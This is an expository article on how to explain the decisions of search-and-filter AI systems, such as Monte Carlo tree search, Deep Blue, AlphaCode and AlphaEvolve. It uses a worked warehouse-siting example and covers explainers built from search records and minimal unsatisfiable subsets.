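# Explaining the decisions of AI systems that search and filter but cannot give reasons in words

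## How a system can choose an answer without having reasons

A search-and-filter system is an AI system that generates many candidate answers to a problem, removes those that fail set conditions, and returns the one that scores best. Chess and Go programs work this way, as do programs that route vehicles, look for drug molecules, rank job applicants or rewrite computer code. These systems often choose well, but they end with only a set of candidates and a score for each. They cannot give reasons that others could dispute, as a planner can when recommending a plot of land. Explaining such a system's decision therefore means giving people something they can use in place of the missing reasons.

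Explainable AI, the field that studies such problems, developed mainly around neural networks, which are large sets of connected numbers adjusted using examples. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers argued that this focus had led the field to largely neglect another "black box", the huge trees of actions, outcomes and estimates that a program builds before it chooses a move.

### Generator, filters, scorer, selection

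The process starts with a generator, which produces the candidates. A candidate is one possible answer, such as a move, a molecule, a program or a job applicant. The generator may list every possibility, as a chess program lists the legal moves, or it may sample from a space too large to list, as a language model does when it writes thousands of versions of the same program. Filters then thin the candidates out. A filter is a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet to stay in consideration. The scorer, which is either a formula or a model that has learned from data, gives each survivor a number, and the selection step returns the survivor with the highest number. In symbols, with C for the set of candidates, f₁ to fₖ for the filters and s for the scorer, the answer x* is

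x* = argmax s(x), over all x in C with f₁(x) = … = fₖ(x) = 1.

A scorer weighs a candidate's qualities against each other, so a low price can make up for a long drive. A filter rejects any candidate that misses its limit, even slightly, however good the candidate is otherwise. "It scored lower" and "it failed a condition" are therefore different explanations of why a candidate wasn't chosen.

Many systems repeat these steps, using the best candidates so far to guide the generator's next batch. The system can also store a search record of which candidates it considered, how they scored and why it dropped them.

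### A warehouse site from a million candidates

Suppose a retailer wants to build a warehouse in a region 100 kilometres square. The generator divides the region into one-hectare plots, which gives one million candidates. The first filter removes the 700,000 plots that would cost more than $12 million to buy and build on. The second removes another 180,000 whose average drive to the retailer's shops is more than 60 kilometres. The last removes 30,000 more with a yearly flood risk above 1%, leaving 90,000 candidates.

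The scorer turns each measurement into points, from 0 at the filter's limit to 100 at a cost, drive or risk of zero. It then adds the points up with weights that the retailer's staff have chosen:

score = 0.5 × cost points + 0.3 × drive points + 0.2 × flood points.

Three of the million plots are enough to show what happens.

| Site | Cost | Average drive | Yearly flood risk | Points (cost, drive, flood) | Outcome |
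|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7.2 million | 18 km | 0.2% | 40, 70, 80 | Score 57.0, chosen |
| B | $6.6 million | 24 km | 0.2% | 45, 60, 80 | Score 56.5, second |
| C | $3.0 million | 12 km | 1.1% | None | Failed the flood filter |

At the end, the system has a score and three measurements for each of the 90,000 plots that passed every filter. For every other plot, it has only the name of the filter that removed it. Because the filters run in order, a plot that failed on cost was never checked for flood risk, and the record doesn't show whether it would have failed that filter too.

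The system also never worked out why A is better than B. It compared 57.0 with 56.5 and kept the larger number. A person can do the subtraction afterwards and find that A gains 3 points on the drive and loses 2.5 on cost, but that leaves open whether a drive 6 km shorter is worth $600,000. The answer depends on the weights, which set the value of each kilometre of average drive at $120,000. The staff who set the weights may never have seen that figure, let alone defended it. The system has no data on why the flood limit is 1% and not 2%, or on anything outside its three measurements, such as planning permission, a weak bridge on the access road, or the neighbours.

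Such omissions are common in practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's program-writing system AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, found that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules the system needed to reach valid solutions. They could not write down everything they wanted at the start, and discovered much of it only when early results went wrong.

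### Monte Carlo tree search

A formula can rate each warehouse site on its own, but a move in a board game is harder to rate because its value depends on what both players do next. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates that value by playing out many possible futures and counting how they end. Researchers introduced the method in 2006 for the game of Go. According to the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021), MCTS raised Go programs from average to advanced amateur level, and its basic form needs only the rules of the game.

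The program keeps a tree in memory, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has tried. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Soemers and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps that the program repeats until it runs out of time or reaches a set number of repetitions. It moves down the tree to a position that still has an untried move (selection). It adds one of that position's untried moves to the tree at random (expansion). It then plays the game from there to the end, in the simplest version with random moves for both sides (the play-out, or simulation). Finally, it goes back up the path, adding one visit to each position and updating its average result (backpropagation).

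The selection step decides where the effort goes. At each position the program follows the move with the highest value of

v + K × √(ln N / n),

where v is the move's average result so far, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and K is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with few visits, whose averages are still unreliable. For results that run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual first value of K to try.

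Suppose a position has 1,000 visits and two legal moves. Move P has 700 visits and has won 62% of its simulations, and move Q has 300 visits and has won 55%. The formula gives P 0.760 and Q 0.765, so the next simulation goes to Q, although Q has the worse results. But if the search ended now, the program would play P, because the usual final rule is to play the move with the most visits. A high average may come from a few lucky simulations, whereas a move gets many visits only if its results stay good as the search keeps returning to it. Some versions instead play the move with the highest average, which is the rule that Świechowski and colleagues state.

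*Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), a paper on specialised hardware, gives 5,000 repetitions per move as typical for Go. It also notes that a single neural network evaluation can replace the random play-out.

MCTS fits the general pattern, but interleaves the steps. The rules of the game act as the filter, the simulations supply the scores, and the visit counts determine the selection. At the end, the program has only "700 visits, 62%". The percentage is the share of simulated games won, possibly between players who move at random. Kowalski and colleagues point out that in tactical games, where the winning line is narrow, the averages may settle too slowly and the program may choose wrongly. The method has nonetheless spread beyond games to planning chemical syntheses, scheduling security patrols and routing vehicles.

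### From Deep Blue to AlphaEvolve

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an older search method. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play and assumed that each side would choose its best move. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. The score of a position was essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 patterns. People had created most of these by hand and named them in chess terms, such as king safety, passed pawns and rooks on the seventh rank. One rule gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues call that rule critically important in the second game against Kasparov. A chess player can understand each of these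 patterns and rules, but Deep Blue chose its move by comparing sums for positions many moves ahead that never appeared on the board.

AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system since overtaken by later models, attempted programming contest problems by generating many programs and filtering them. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write up to a million programs for a single problem. To vary the programs, they asked for half in Python and half in C++, and added random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the request. They then discarded every program that failed the few worked examples supplied with the problem. This removed about 99% of the programs overall, and all of them on roughly one problem in ten.

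When thousands of programs survived filtering, AlphaCode had to choose the ten it could submit. A second model generated new test inputs, and the system ran every surviving program on them and clustered those that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this worked because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. In ten contests with more than 5,000 entrants each, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3%. It in effect ranked programs by how many others behaved the same way, and no part of the process examined why a program's method solved the problem.

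The current example is AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator written by the user scores the result, and a database keeps promising versions as material for further proposals. Tests of increasing difficulty can filter out weak programs before the stages that need more computation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same pattern for code that computes on encrypted data, with only correct, top-ranked programs returning to the database. The results that Novikov and colleagues report include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, which had stood for 56 years.

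The language models inside AlphaEvolve do produce reasons. In one example that Novikov and colleagues print, the model begins its changes to an image-recognition program with a short paragraph explaining that the present network is small, that a larger one could learn more complex features, and that a certain training method is generally better. The evaluator then runs the changed program and measures its accuracy. The paragraph may have shaped the code, but it does not affect whether the program is kept. Users can add a language model to judge qualities such as simplicity, and its verdict is also used as a score or as grounds for discarding the program.

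Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026. In the announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the payments company Klarna reports that a three-week run explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs and found rewrites "no engineer would have tried". This is a customer's testimonial on a vendor's page, but it illustrates why such changes are hard to explain, since engineers who would not have tried a change have no ready account of why it works.

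### Three sources of opacity

Such choices are hard to explain for three reasons, which do not always occur together. One is the number of candidates. A person with a calculator can check the score of site A, but not the scores of all 90,000 sites. Baier and Kaisers note that a tree with thousands of positions, each with its own statistics, is hard to debug even for the designer of the search, and that an ordinary user cannot follow it in real time. Repeating the search may not help. Deep Blue divided its work among hundreds of processors, and small differences in timing could change the course of the search from one run to the next. With so many candidates, the top score may also be partly due to luck.

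The scorer may be unreadable as well. The warehouse formula has three weights, and Deep Blue's thousands of values had names, but a neural network used as a scorer has far more numbers, and they have no names. In DeepMind's AlphaGo and similar later Go programs, networks both rate positions and steer the search towards some moves and away from others. Someone who traces a decision down through such a program's search tree ends at a number from the network, without an explanation. Better tools for reading neural networks would help explain that number, but they would not make the tree smaller.

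Even a small search with a readable scorer may have no step that uses a human concept. Basic MCTS has no neural network, its arithmetic fits on a page, and its tree for a game with three legal moves would be small enough to print. But it uses only rules, visit counts and results, and nothing in it corresponds to an attack, a threat or a sacrifice. Chess endgame tables, which list the right move for every position with a few pieces, are the most extreme case. Deep Blue is an intermediate case because its scoring included king safety, but its search never formed a plan to attack the king.

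### What an explanation is for

Whether an answer is good enough depends on what the person needs it for. Baier and Kaisers imagine a rescue robot that tells its supervisor only that moving left raises the chance of clearing the first floor within ten minutes by 11%. Even if the figure were accurate, the supervisor would still want to know what might happen next and which other outcomes the robot had considered.

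In the warehouse case, the retailer's board may only want reassurance before it signs. A trainee planner wants to learn how to pick good sites without the program. The owner of site C, who lost a sale over a tenth of a percentage point, wants grounds to challenge the flood estimate. The engineer who maintains the system wants to find and correct errors, such as measuring drives over a bridge that has closed. A reassuring summary may be enough for the board but would be useless to the owner of site C.

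Much of the earlier research assumed that the machine's plan was the best one, so explanation only had to correct the user's misunderstandings or persuade the user to accept the plan. Baier and Kaisers objected that a search under time pressure is rarely guaranteed to find the best plan. A grandmaster who trains with a chess program will sometimes be right to disagree with it, and the supervisor of a rescue robot receives information that the robot lacks. Baier and Kaisers therefore argued that explanation should run in both directions and be able to change the decision. Their paper explains why such exchanges would be desirable, but it proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, so it does not show that they work.

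Explanations also differ in form. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system chose one candidate over another. For example, site A beat site B because it scored 3 points more for its shorter drive and only 2.5 fewer for its higher cost. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different choice. For example, a price cut of just over $120,000 would have put B first. Site C would have passed the filter and won with a score of 61.5 if its flood risk had been 1.0% instead of 1.1%.

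In a tree search these questions can be harder to answer, because the search may have skipped the option the person asks about. Baier and Kaisers describe a chess student who wonders why the program did not capture the enemy queen. The program may have spent almost no effort on the capture because it looked bad from the start, leaving little information to explain the choice. They propose running a new search that favours the capture and comparing the two results, which will occasionally show that the student was right.

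A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the decision, rather than just sounding plausible. Suppose the retailer tells its board that site A beat site B because of its low flood risk. Site A does have a low flood risk, and the board would probably accept the explanation. But B has exactly the same risk, so flooding cannot have decided between them. A board member worried about the cost of the land would also not learn that it nearly changed the choice to B.

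## The view that the record of the search is the explanation

One way to keep an explanation faithful is to take it straight from the search record. On this view, the explanation already exists when a search-and-filter system makes its choice, so nobody needs to invent reasons afterwards. People only need a way to look things up in the record and understand what they find.

The case for this view rests on a comparison with systems that do not search. A neural network can learn to turn a chess position directly into a move. If a student asks why it did not move the knight, its designers can report that the knight move scored lower, but the network never computed what would have followed. According to Baier and Kaisers, the reasons behind such a system's preferences disappear during training. Designers can recover some of them by keeping extra statistics or running simulations later, but the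 statistics cover only events that someone chose to track. Designers can also highlight the squares that most influenced the network, but this does not show the student what would have happened there.

A chess program that searches has usually tried other moves, such as a knight move, before it chooses one. Its search tree contains the replies it considered, the positions they led to and the results. If someone asks why it didn't move the knight, the tree may already contain the answer, for example that the opponent wins a rook in most of the continuations. Anyone with access to the tree can check this. The visit count also shows whether the program barely looked at the knight move.

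An explanation taken from the search record accurately describes the search, but it may be wrong about the game. If a chess program misjudged a knight, the record will include that mistake. The record is still useful in that case, because someone can use it to find the mistake.

### Explainable search as a research programme

Baier and Kaisers proposed "explainable search" as a research direction in 2020. Most earlier work on systems that make sequences of decisions had either described a system's behaviour as a whole or explained one decision without its consequences. With these approaches, a chess tutor would either describe how it plays in general or comment on a single move. Explainable search explains the current decision together with the futures that could follow from it.

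Baier and Kaisers set out six research challenges. They argue that explanation should be a conversation, because an answer about a search tends to raise more questions. A chess student may ask whether a knight could replace the bishop in a plan, and three moves later why the program has stopped attacking the rook. Information should also flow both ways between the user and the system. Over a longer period, the system should keep track of what a user knows, so that a rescue robot doesn't repeat what its supervisor learned a few minutes ago. The system should also plan with explanation in mind, for instance by behaving more predictably when the supervisor is too busy to ask questions.

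The remaining two challenges concern gaps in the record. One is the neglected branch, such as the queen capture that puzzled the chess student. The other is that when a neural network guides the search, an explanation must also account for the network's outputs. Baier and Kaisers suggest pointing out surprises, such as a position that the network rated highly but deeper search found disastrous. They also warn that even if the user turns out to be right about a neglected move, the program may still have divided its limited time sensibly.

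In a second paper, Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, turned part of this programme into working commands for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. (In Breakthrough, each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board.) Three of the commands leave the decision alone:

- *explain decision* shows the most likely next moves and compares the alternatives, with phrases such as "probably worse" or "definitely worse" that depend on how certain the averages are;
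- *why not* compares the chosen move with one that the user names;
- *explore* lets the user walk through the tree, down to positions where the estimates rest on only a few simulations.

The other three can change it. With *think about*, the user makes the program run more simulations on a neglected move. With *expect response*, the user tells the program how the opponent will answer a certain move, such as with an obvious recapture, and the program repeats the search on that assumption. With *search together*, the program pauses at an important future position and lets the user decide what to do there. After each of these, the program compares the new result with the old one.

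These commands make the two-way exchange concrete, but they carry a risk. In Baier and Kaisers's versions, the program treats the user's advice as a fixed rule, so if the user is wrong about the opponent's reply, the search cannot correct the mistake and the new recommendation may be worse than the old one. Baier and Kaisers leave softer forms of advice to later work.

Baier and Kaisers did not test the commands on users. In *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame* (2023), Sironi, Wilbik and Winands later tried out several types of MCTS explanation on a puzzle game, and another group built and tested an explainer for a public transport service.

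### A logic-based explainer for transit dispatch

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, worked on a service in which passengers request shared rides. When a request arrives, MCTS simulates possible future requests and assigns the passenger to a vehicle. Vehicle capacity and a maximum ride time act as filters. The score combines the share of requests served with the punctuality of pick-ups and drop-offs. A dispatcher who sees the assignment may wonder why a closer vehicle didn't get the trip.

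The dispatcher asks a question by filling in the blanks in a template. One template is for asking whether a certain passenger will arrive or board early or late, so the dispatcher might enter "passenger 1", "drop off" and "late". The templates limit the questions to those the planner has data on.

The explainer then turns the question into a formula of computation tree logic, a notation that computer scientists use to state what must hold in a branching set of futures. For this question the formula is

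AG (t_est ≤ t_d + t_a),

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d is the time the passenger requested, and t_a is the delay that the service allows. The letter A stands for "on all branches" and G for "at every point along them". In words: in every future in the tree, and at every point in it, the passenger's estimated drop-off is no later than the requested time plus the allowed delay. Replacing G with F changes "at every point" to "at some point". A formula with AF can therefore state that every branch eventually reaches a point where the passenger has arrived.

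In the third step, the explainer checks the formula against each state in the search tree. A single late arrival among hundreds of simulated futures makes an AG formula false, so a yes-or-no result would be little use to a dispatcher. The explainer therefore also records each violation and calculates how often violations occur and how large they are.

Finally, it puts these figures into an answer template. In the sample answer, a passenger wants to arrive by 5:33, and the planner has simulated about 150 futures. The suggested vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases, with an average delay of 23 minutes and a range from 19 to 27. According to the answer, the main reason is that the vehicle makes about four other stops first. The number of stops comes from the planner's data, but the claim that they cause the delay is fixed wording in the template. The claim is a reasonable guess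 about minibuses that the designers made in advance for every passenger.

A "why not" question goes through the same steps with more formulas. If a dispatcher asks why the passenger didn't get another vehicle, the explainer first checks whether that vehicle would break a hard limit. If it wouldn't, the explainer compares efficiency. In one sample answer, the recommended vehicle scored 192 and the alternative 35. The answer also reports that the recommended vehicle did more than 400% better on trips served and more than 450% better on punctuality. These are parts of the score, so they partly explain the difference, but the answer does not include the weights that combine them.

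If the search barely explored the vehicle that the dispatcher asks about, the explainer runs MCTS again from that branch, without repeating the whole search. In a third sample, this produced 74 new futures. The passenger arrived too early in 84% of them, by about 33 minutes, and the planner kept its original choice. This is a practical way to handle barely explored branches, but the explanation then describes a search that took place after the decision.

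### The survey and its baselines

An and colleagues showed 82 people five routing problems, each with the planner's decision and three kinds of explanation. The first was a map of passengers and vehicles that marked any broken rules, similar to what dispatchers see today. The second was a picture of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. The third was the text explainer, which let participants choose questions to ask. Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale for how well they understood it, how satisfying it was, how complete it seemed, and how much it helped them judge the planner's reliability.

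The text explainer got the highest average rating on all four points in all five problems. Participants preferred it whether or not they knew anything about MCTS, though the margin was wider among those who knew nothing. Across the three types of question, participants rated the amount of detail between 4.28 and 4.35 out of 5.

Three features of the study weaken this result as evidence. The researchers recruited participants through mass emails and Slack messages at their institutes, and about 73% were unfamiliar with this kind of transport service, so few resembled the dispatchers the tool was meant for. The text explainer was also the only one of the three that let people ask questions, so it is hard to separate the value of the logic from the value of interaction. Finally, the researchers asked participants to rate their own understanding but did not test it.

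Participants tended to agree, with averages of about 4 out of 5, that the explanations showed how accurate the planner was. This rating calls for particular caution because the figures in the sample answers come from the planner's own simulations, and none of the answers compares those simulations with real journeys. If the planner underestimated traffic, its explanations would contain the same error.

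### Extra data from search enhancements

The transit explainer depends on people who know that lateness and capacity matter. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, asked what a program could explain without such knowledge. They worked with Ludii, a system that contains more than 1,400 games, many of them little studied. They concede that a plain search tree holds relatively little information, most of which is hard to put in readable form. They propose using well-known additions to MCTS that researchers developed to improve play and that also store more data.

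| Addition | Data it keeps | What an explanation can include |
|---|---|---|
| Score bounds | The worst and best results still possible after a move | Whether the move wins or loses by force |
| Move averages (MAST) | A move's average result in all simulations, whatever the position | Whether the move is good in general or only here |
| Move sequences (NST) | The average result of short sequences of moves | Whether the move is a good reply to the opponent's last one |
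| Pooled results (GRAVE) | The average result of simulations in which the move came up later as well as at once | Whether these wider results influenced the choice |
| Proof-number search | The estimated work needed to prove a win or a loss | Which side is closer to a forced win |

Proven results add the most to an explanation. In one Connect Four position, five simulations gave a move an average score equivalent to a 60% chance of winning, but the score bounds showed that the opponent could force a win against it. An explanation based only on the average would have made this losing move look promising. A proven win also gives the user a line of play to follow on the board, with no percentages to interpret.

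Move averages can show that a choice was unusual. In a game of Breakthrough, the program chose a move with an estimated 87% chance of winning, although three other moves had clearly better averages across all positions. But the alternatives all had much lower averages than the chosen move when played in reply to the opponent's previous move. A player can learn from this that the move is strong here but should not be played habitually.

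A stranger explanation came from a game of Gomoku, in which players place stones and try to get five in a row. The program ran 4,671 simulations of a position with 221 legal moves and chose the point K12. According to its explanation, the position was balanced and K12 had an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, but 95 other moves had higher estimates. The best of them, M14, was 45.09 percentage points higher, at 100%. The explanation then attributes the choice to the pooled results, in which M14 did slightly worse than K12.

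M14's perfect record was probably luck, so it doesn't show that the program passed over a certain win. K12 received 1,111 of the simulations, which leaves an average of about 16 for each of the other 220 moves, and many received far fewer. A move that wins half of its games will win its first two simulations a quarter of the time, so dozens of moves can show a perfect record by luck. Pooled results help because they give moves with few simulations a larger sample. K14, for example, had only five simulations of its own but 1,090 in the pooled count.

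The explanation lists 89 moves as "highly likely" wins and 84 as "highly likely" losses. These figures can't both be right if the position is balanced, as the explanation also says, because a player with even one likely win would be well ahead. The near-even split is about what one or two simulations per move would produce. The program's data include the visit counts that would clear this up, but the generated text omits them. The text openly reports the 95 moves, but it is still likely to mislead anyone who doesn't know how MCTS works.

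The additions also have drawbacks. Several steer the search, so a program that stores more data for its explanations may also choose different moves. Kowalski and colleagues note that consistent descriptions become harder to write as the number of additions grows. They present the work as a proof of concept, describe the text it produces as repetitive and too technical, and report no tests with users.

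### Whether the record is too large to explain anything

A full record may be accurate and still explain nothing, because nobody can read it. The transit survey supports this objection. About 60% of the participants had at least a basic knowledge of MCTS, but they rated the picture of the search tree below the text on every point. On average, participants also found the tree harder to understand than a simple map, and their understanding of it didn't improve much over the five problems. This study provides the best support for explanations drawn from the record, but it also shows that the record explains poorly when people just look at it.

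Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025), in *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining*, met the same problem in checkers reduced to three pieces a side. They recorded an MCTS player's moves over 100 games and used process mining, which turns event logs into flow diagrams. The diagram of all 100 games was too complex to follow. They drew a readable one from a log of ten events, but acknowledge that it may not represent the player's strategy. Their log contained only the moves the program played, and a log of every move it considered would have been far larger.

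Supporters of the view can reply that nobody needs to read the whole record, because a user can ask a question and get the relevant part, as in the transit explainer. People can also check single steps without understanding the rest. Lam, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), with a program that plays a strategy game in which two sides buy troops and attack each other's bases. For each decision, the program considers 20 of its own actions against 10 by the opponent, and then 5 against 3 one wave later, which gives 3,000 predicted positions at the end of the tree.

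Five of the program's developers and designers spent about four hours looking for errors in 13 games it had lost. Their interface first showed only the line of play the program rated best, and they opened other branches as needed. In one branch, a badly damaged base regained health, which the rules make impossible. In another, the opponent had troops of a type that it had no building to produce. Elsewhere, purchases in one lane changed the predicted number of troops in the other. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise these errors, and each one pointed to a mistake in the program's learned model of the game.

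This is good evidence that parts of a record can be useful, and that finding them depends heavily on knowing where to look. The developers learned to skip the early decisions and go to the moments just before the program's estimated chance of winning fell sharply, which they found largely by hand. A dispatcher with a passenger waiting doesn't have four hours, and an outsider wouldn't know which drop was suspicious.

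Another reply is to shrink the tree automatically. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) proposes a measure for this based on entropy, which is high when the search spread its visits over many moves and zero when it followed a single line. A program then looks for the smaller tree with the highest value of

H − β × N × log A,

where H is the entropy of the tree, N is its number of positions, A is the number of possible actions, and β sets how strongly size counts against it. Testing every possible reduction would take too long, so the program removes branches by a quicker method that may miss the best result. In one example, a tree with 100 visits shrinks to 47.

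### What a summary omits

The choice of what to leave out of such a reduction affects what people can discover. The entropy measure favours the parts of the tree where the search spread its effort. A person who suspects a mistake may instead want to see a branch that the search stopped exploring after three simulations.

Baier and Kaisers divide explaining a search into two operations. Tree simplification picks the few futures to show, and subtree summarisation condenses everything beneath them into a short description, such as how often a certain piece survives. People have to decide in advance which descriptions matter. The transit explainer has the same limitation. A dispatcher can ask about lateness, capacity or fuel, but can't ask about a driver near the end of a long shift unless someone has written that question in.

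*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a small change to the problem can force experts to redesign the question types and formulas. Its method instead has a language model answer questions from the search tree. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logic and adds a language model so that users can ask questions in their own words.

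The best reply to the objection about omission is that a summary of a search record can be checked against that record. If a user doubts what the text explainer reports about a vehicle, someone can open the branch and count. The *explore* command gives users that access directly. A short explanation can therefore be acceptable if readers can reach the data behind it. The Gomoku text would mislead far fewer people if it gave the number of simulations beside each percentage.

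### Preference without merit

Even a complete and readable record may leave out what the person wanted to know. Lu and colleagues write that visit counts and value estimates "do not directly explain" why a program chose one action over another. In the Gomoku case, the user learns that the program preferred K12, and by how much on each measure, but not whether K12 blocks a row of stones or starts one.

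The true cause of a choice sometimes gives no reason to agree with it. MCTS can neglect a good move for a long time because another move happened to win its first few simulations. Baier and Kaisers call such neglected moves "unlucky", and designed the *think about* command for them. If a student asks why the program did not recommend one of these moves, the faithful answer is that the move lost some early games between random players.

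Defenders of the record reply that an action should be judged by its consequences, and that a search tree contains many of them. Baier and Kaisers take this position, and their program for the game Breakthrough compares the recommended move with the alternatives by how often each piece gets captured and how far each side is likely to advance. A player can understand "this move usually saves the piece on the left" without knowing anything about visit counts.

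How well this reply works depends on whether the system used those consequences to choose. The transit system did, because punctuality is part of its score, so an answer about late arrivals describes something that helped determine the choice. Basic MCTS for a board game scores only the final result, so the program would have chosen the same move if nobody had counted the captures. The captures happened in the simulations and may well be why one move won more often than another, but that link is an inference that someone adds to the record.

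## Explaining why a candidate was filtered out or ranked first

The filters and the scorer determine the choice, so explanations drawn from them require neither an added inference of that kind nor a full search record. Anyone with the filter conditions, the scoring formula and a way to rerun the system can work out afterwards which conditions ruled a candidate out, what change would have let it win, and how much each of its qualities added to its score.

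### When no candidate survives

Suppose the retailer looks for a second warehouse site and sets five conditions:

- cost: at most $4 million;
- drive: at most 15 km on average;
- flood: a yearly risk of at most 0.5%;
- motorway: a junction within 2 km;
- housing: no homes within 500 metres.

No plot passes all five filters. If they run in that order, the search record shows that the flood filter removed the last few plots, so the staff may relax the flood limit. This wouldn't help, because no plot under $4 million is near a motorway junction.

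The standard way to find such conflicts is to look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS). This is a set of filters that no candidate passes in full, but removing any one filter leaves a set that at least one candidate passes. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (Ijima and Yawata, 2026) mentions product configuration and software requirements among the areas where engineers use these subsets to find contradictions.

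The deletion algorithm finds a minimal set of conflicting conditions by removing the conditions one at a time. If still no plot passes, the removed condition isn't necessary for the conflict and stays out. If a plot now passes, the condition is part of the conflict and goes back in.

| Condition removed | Conditions tested | Does any plot pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Cost, drive, flood, motorway | No | Housing stays out |
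| Motorway | Cost, drive, flood | No | Motorway stays out |
| Flood | Cost, drive | Yes, site C | Flood goes back |
| Drive | Cost, flood | Yes | Drive goes back |
| Cost | Drive, flood | Yes | Cost goes back |

This leaves cost, drive and flood. In this region, cheap land near the shops floods too often.

The result depends on the order of the tests. If the program had tried drive and flood before motorway, it would have ended with cost and motorway instead. Both conflicts are real, but staff who see only one will argue about the wrong limits. "Minimal" is also easy to misread. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) points out that it means nothing more can be removed from the set, though a different set may be smaller.

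Knowing which conditions to give up is often more useful. A minimal correction subset is a set of conditions whose removal lets some candidate through, with none removed needlessly. It must include at least one condition from every minimal unsatisfiable subset. The retailer has three options: give up the cost limit, give up both the drive and motorway conditions, or give up both the flood and motorway conditions.

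A complete list of conflicts is rarely practical. The number of subsets to test grows from 32 for five conditions to more than a billion for 30, and each test may need its own search. Ijima and Yawata note that most programs therefore output each conflict as they find it. Their method trains a neural network to predict which conditions to remove, based on the conflicts found so far. An ordinary solver then corrects the prediction, so a bad prediction takes extra time but doesn't produce a false conflict.

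The deletion algorithm can also return sets of constraints that are too large to be useful as explanations. In *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021), Espasa, Gent and colleagues found that on hard puzzles the algorithm could spend a long time on sets of more than 300 constraints, even though a set of fewer than ten usually existed. They got smaller sets by first removing random groups of constraints and keeping the reduced sets that still contained a conflict.

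### Explaining a forced choice in steps

The same tool can explain a successful result. To show why something must be true, a program assumes it is false and looks for the resulting conflict.

Suppose the retailer has one building crew for three warehouses, in the north, centre and south, and builds one each in spring, summer and autumn. The northern warehouse must come before the central one, the southern plot isn't available in spring, and the central plot isn't available in summer. Only one schedule fits, and a program can explain it in three steps:

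1. The central warehouse can't be built in spring, because the northern one must come first.
2. The southern one can't be built in spring either, so the northern one must be.
3. The central one can't be built in summer, so it goes in autumn and the southern one takes the summer.

Bogaerts and colleagues define each step as a triple (E, S, N), where E holds the facts used, S the conditions used, and N the new facts that follow from them. To find the second step, the program adds "the northern warehouse is not built in spring" to the facts and conditions it already has. No schedule satisfies all of these statements, so the program can extract a minimal unsatisfiable subset of them. Everything in that subset except the added statement belongs to the explanation. In this case, the explanation can consist of the fact from step 1, the condition on the southern plot, and the rule that one warehouse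 is built each season.

Many sequences of steps lead to the same schedule. Bogaerts and colleagues give each possible next step a difficulty score, and their program shows the step with the lowest score. When a step is still too hard to follow, the program explains it with a smaller argument by contradiction. In a puzzle about diners and pasta, one difficult step showed that the farfalle did not cost $8. The program explained this step by assuming that the farfalle did cost $8 and contradicting one of the clues after three short deductions.

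This is an improvement on the explanations of early expert systems, which listed the chain of rules the program had applied. *Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) reports that non-experts often found those chains hard to understand, and that in many cases they served only for debugging.

The best evidence that people reason in similar steps comes from Espasa and colleagues. Their program, Demystify, solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly choosing a small minimal unsatisfiable subset. Its steps matched those in published guides by human experts 89% of the time on average. Part of that agreement comes from how they wrote down the rules. If a program treats "all the numbers in this row are different" as a single condition, every deduction from it has size 1, including ones that people find hard. If it splits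 the rule into pairs of cells, one of the easiest Sudoku techniques needs an extremely large set. Espasa and colleagues had to add a further condition, that each number appears somewhere in the row, so that this technique would need only a small set. The size of an explanation is therefore a good guide to its difficulty only if the conditions are divided up the way people think about them. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) addresses the related problem that users may prefer different explanations, and gives an example of two steps that explain the same Sudoku cell.

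A step-wise explanation proves that the answer is correct, but unlike an explanation taken from the search record, it doesn't show how the solver found it. The solver may have tried thousands of schedules before it reached the one that three steps can justify. The proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether the schedule is the only one possible, but it doesn't help an engineer understand why the solver took an hour.

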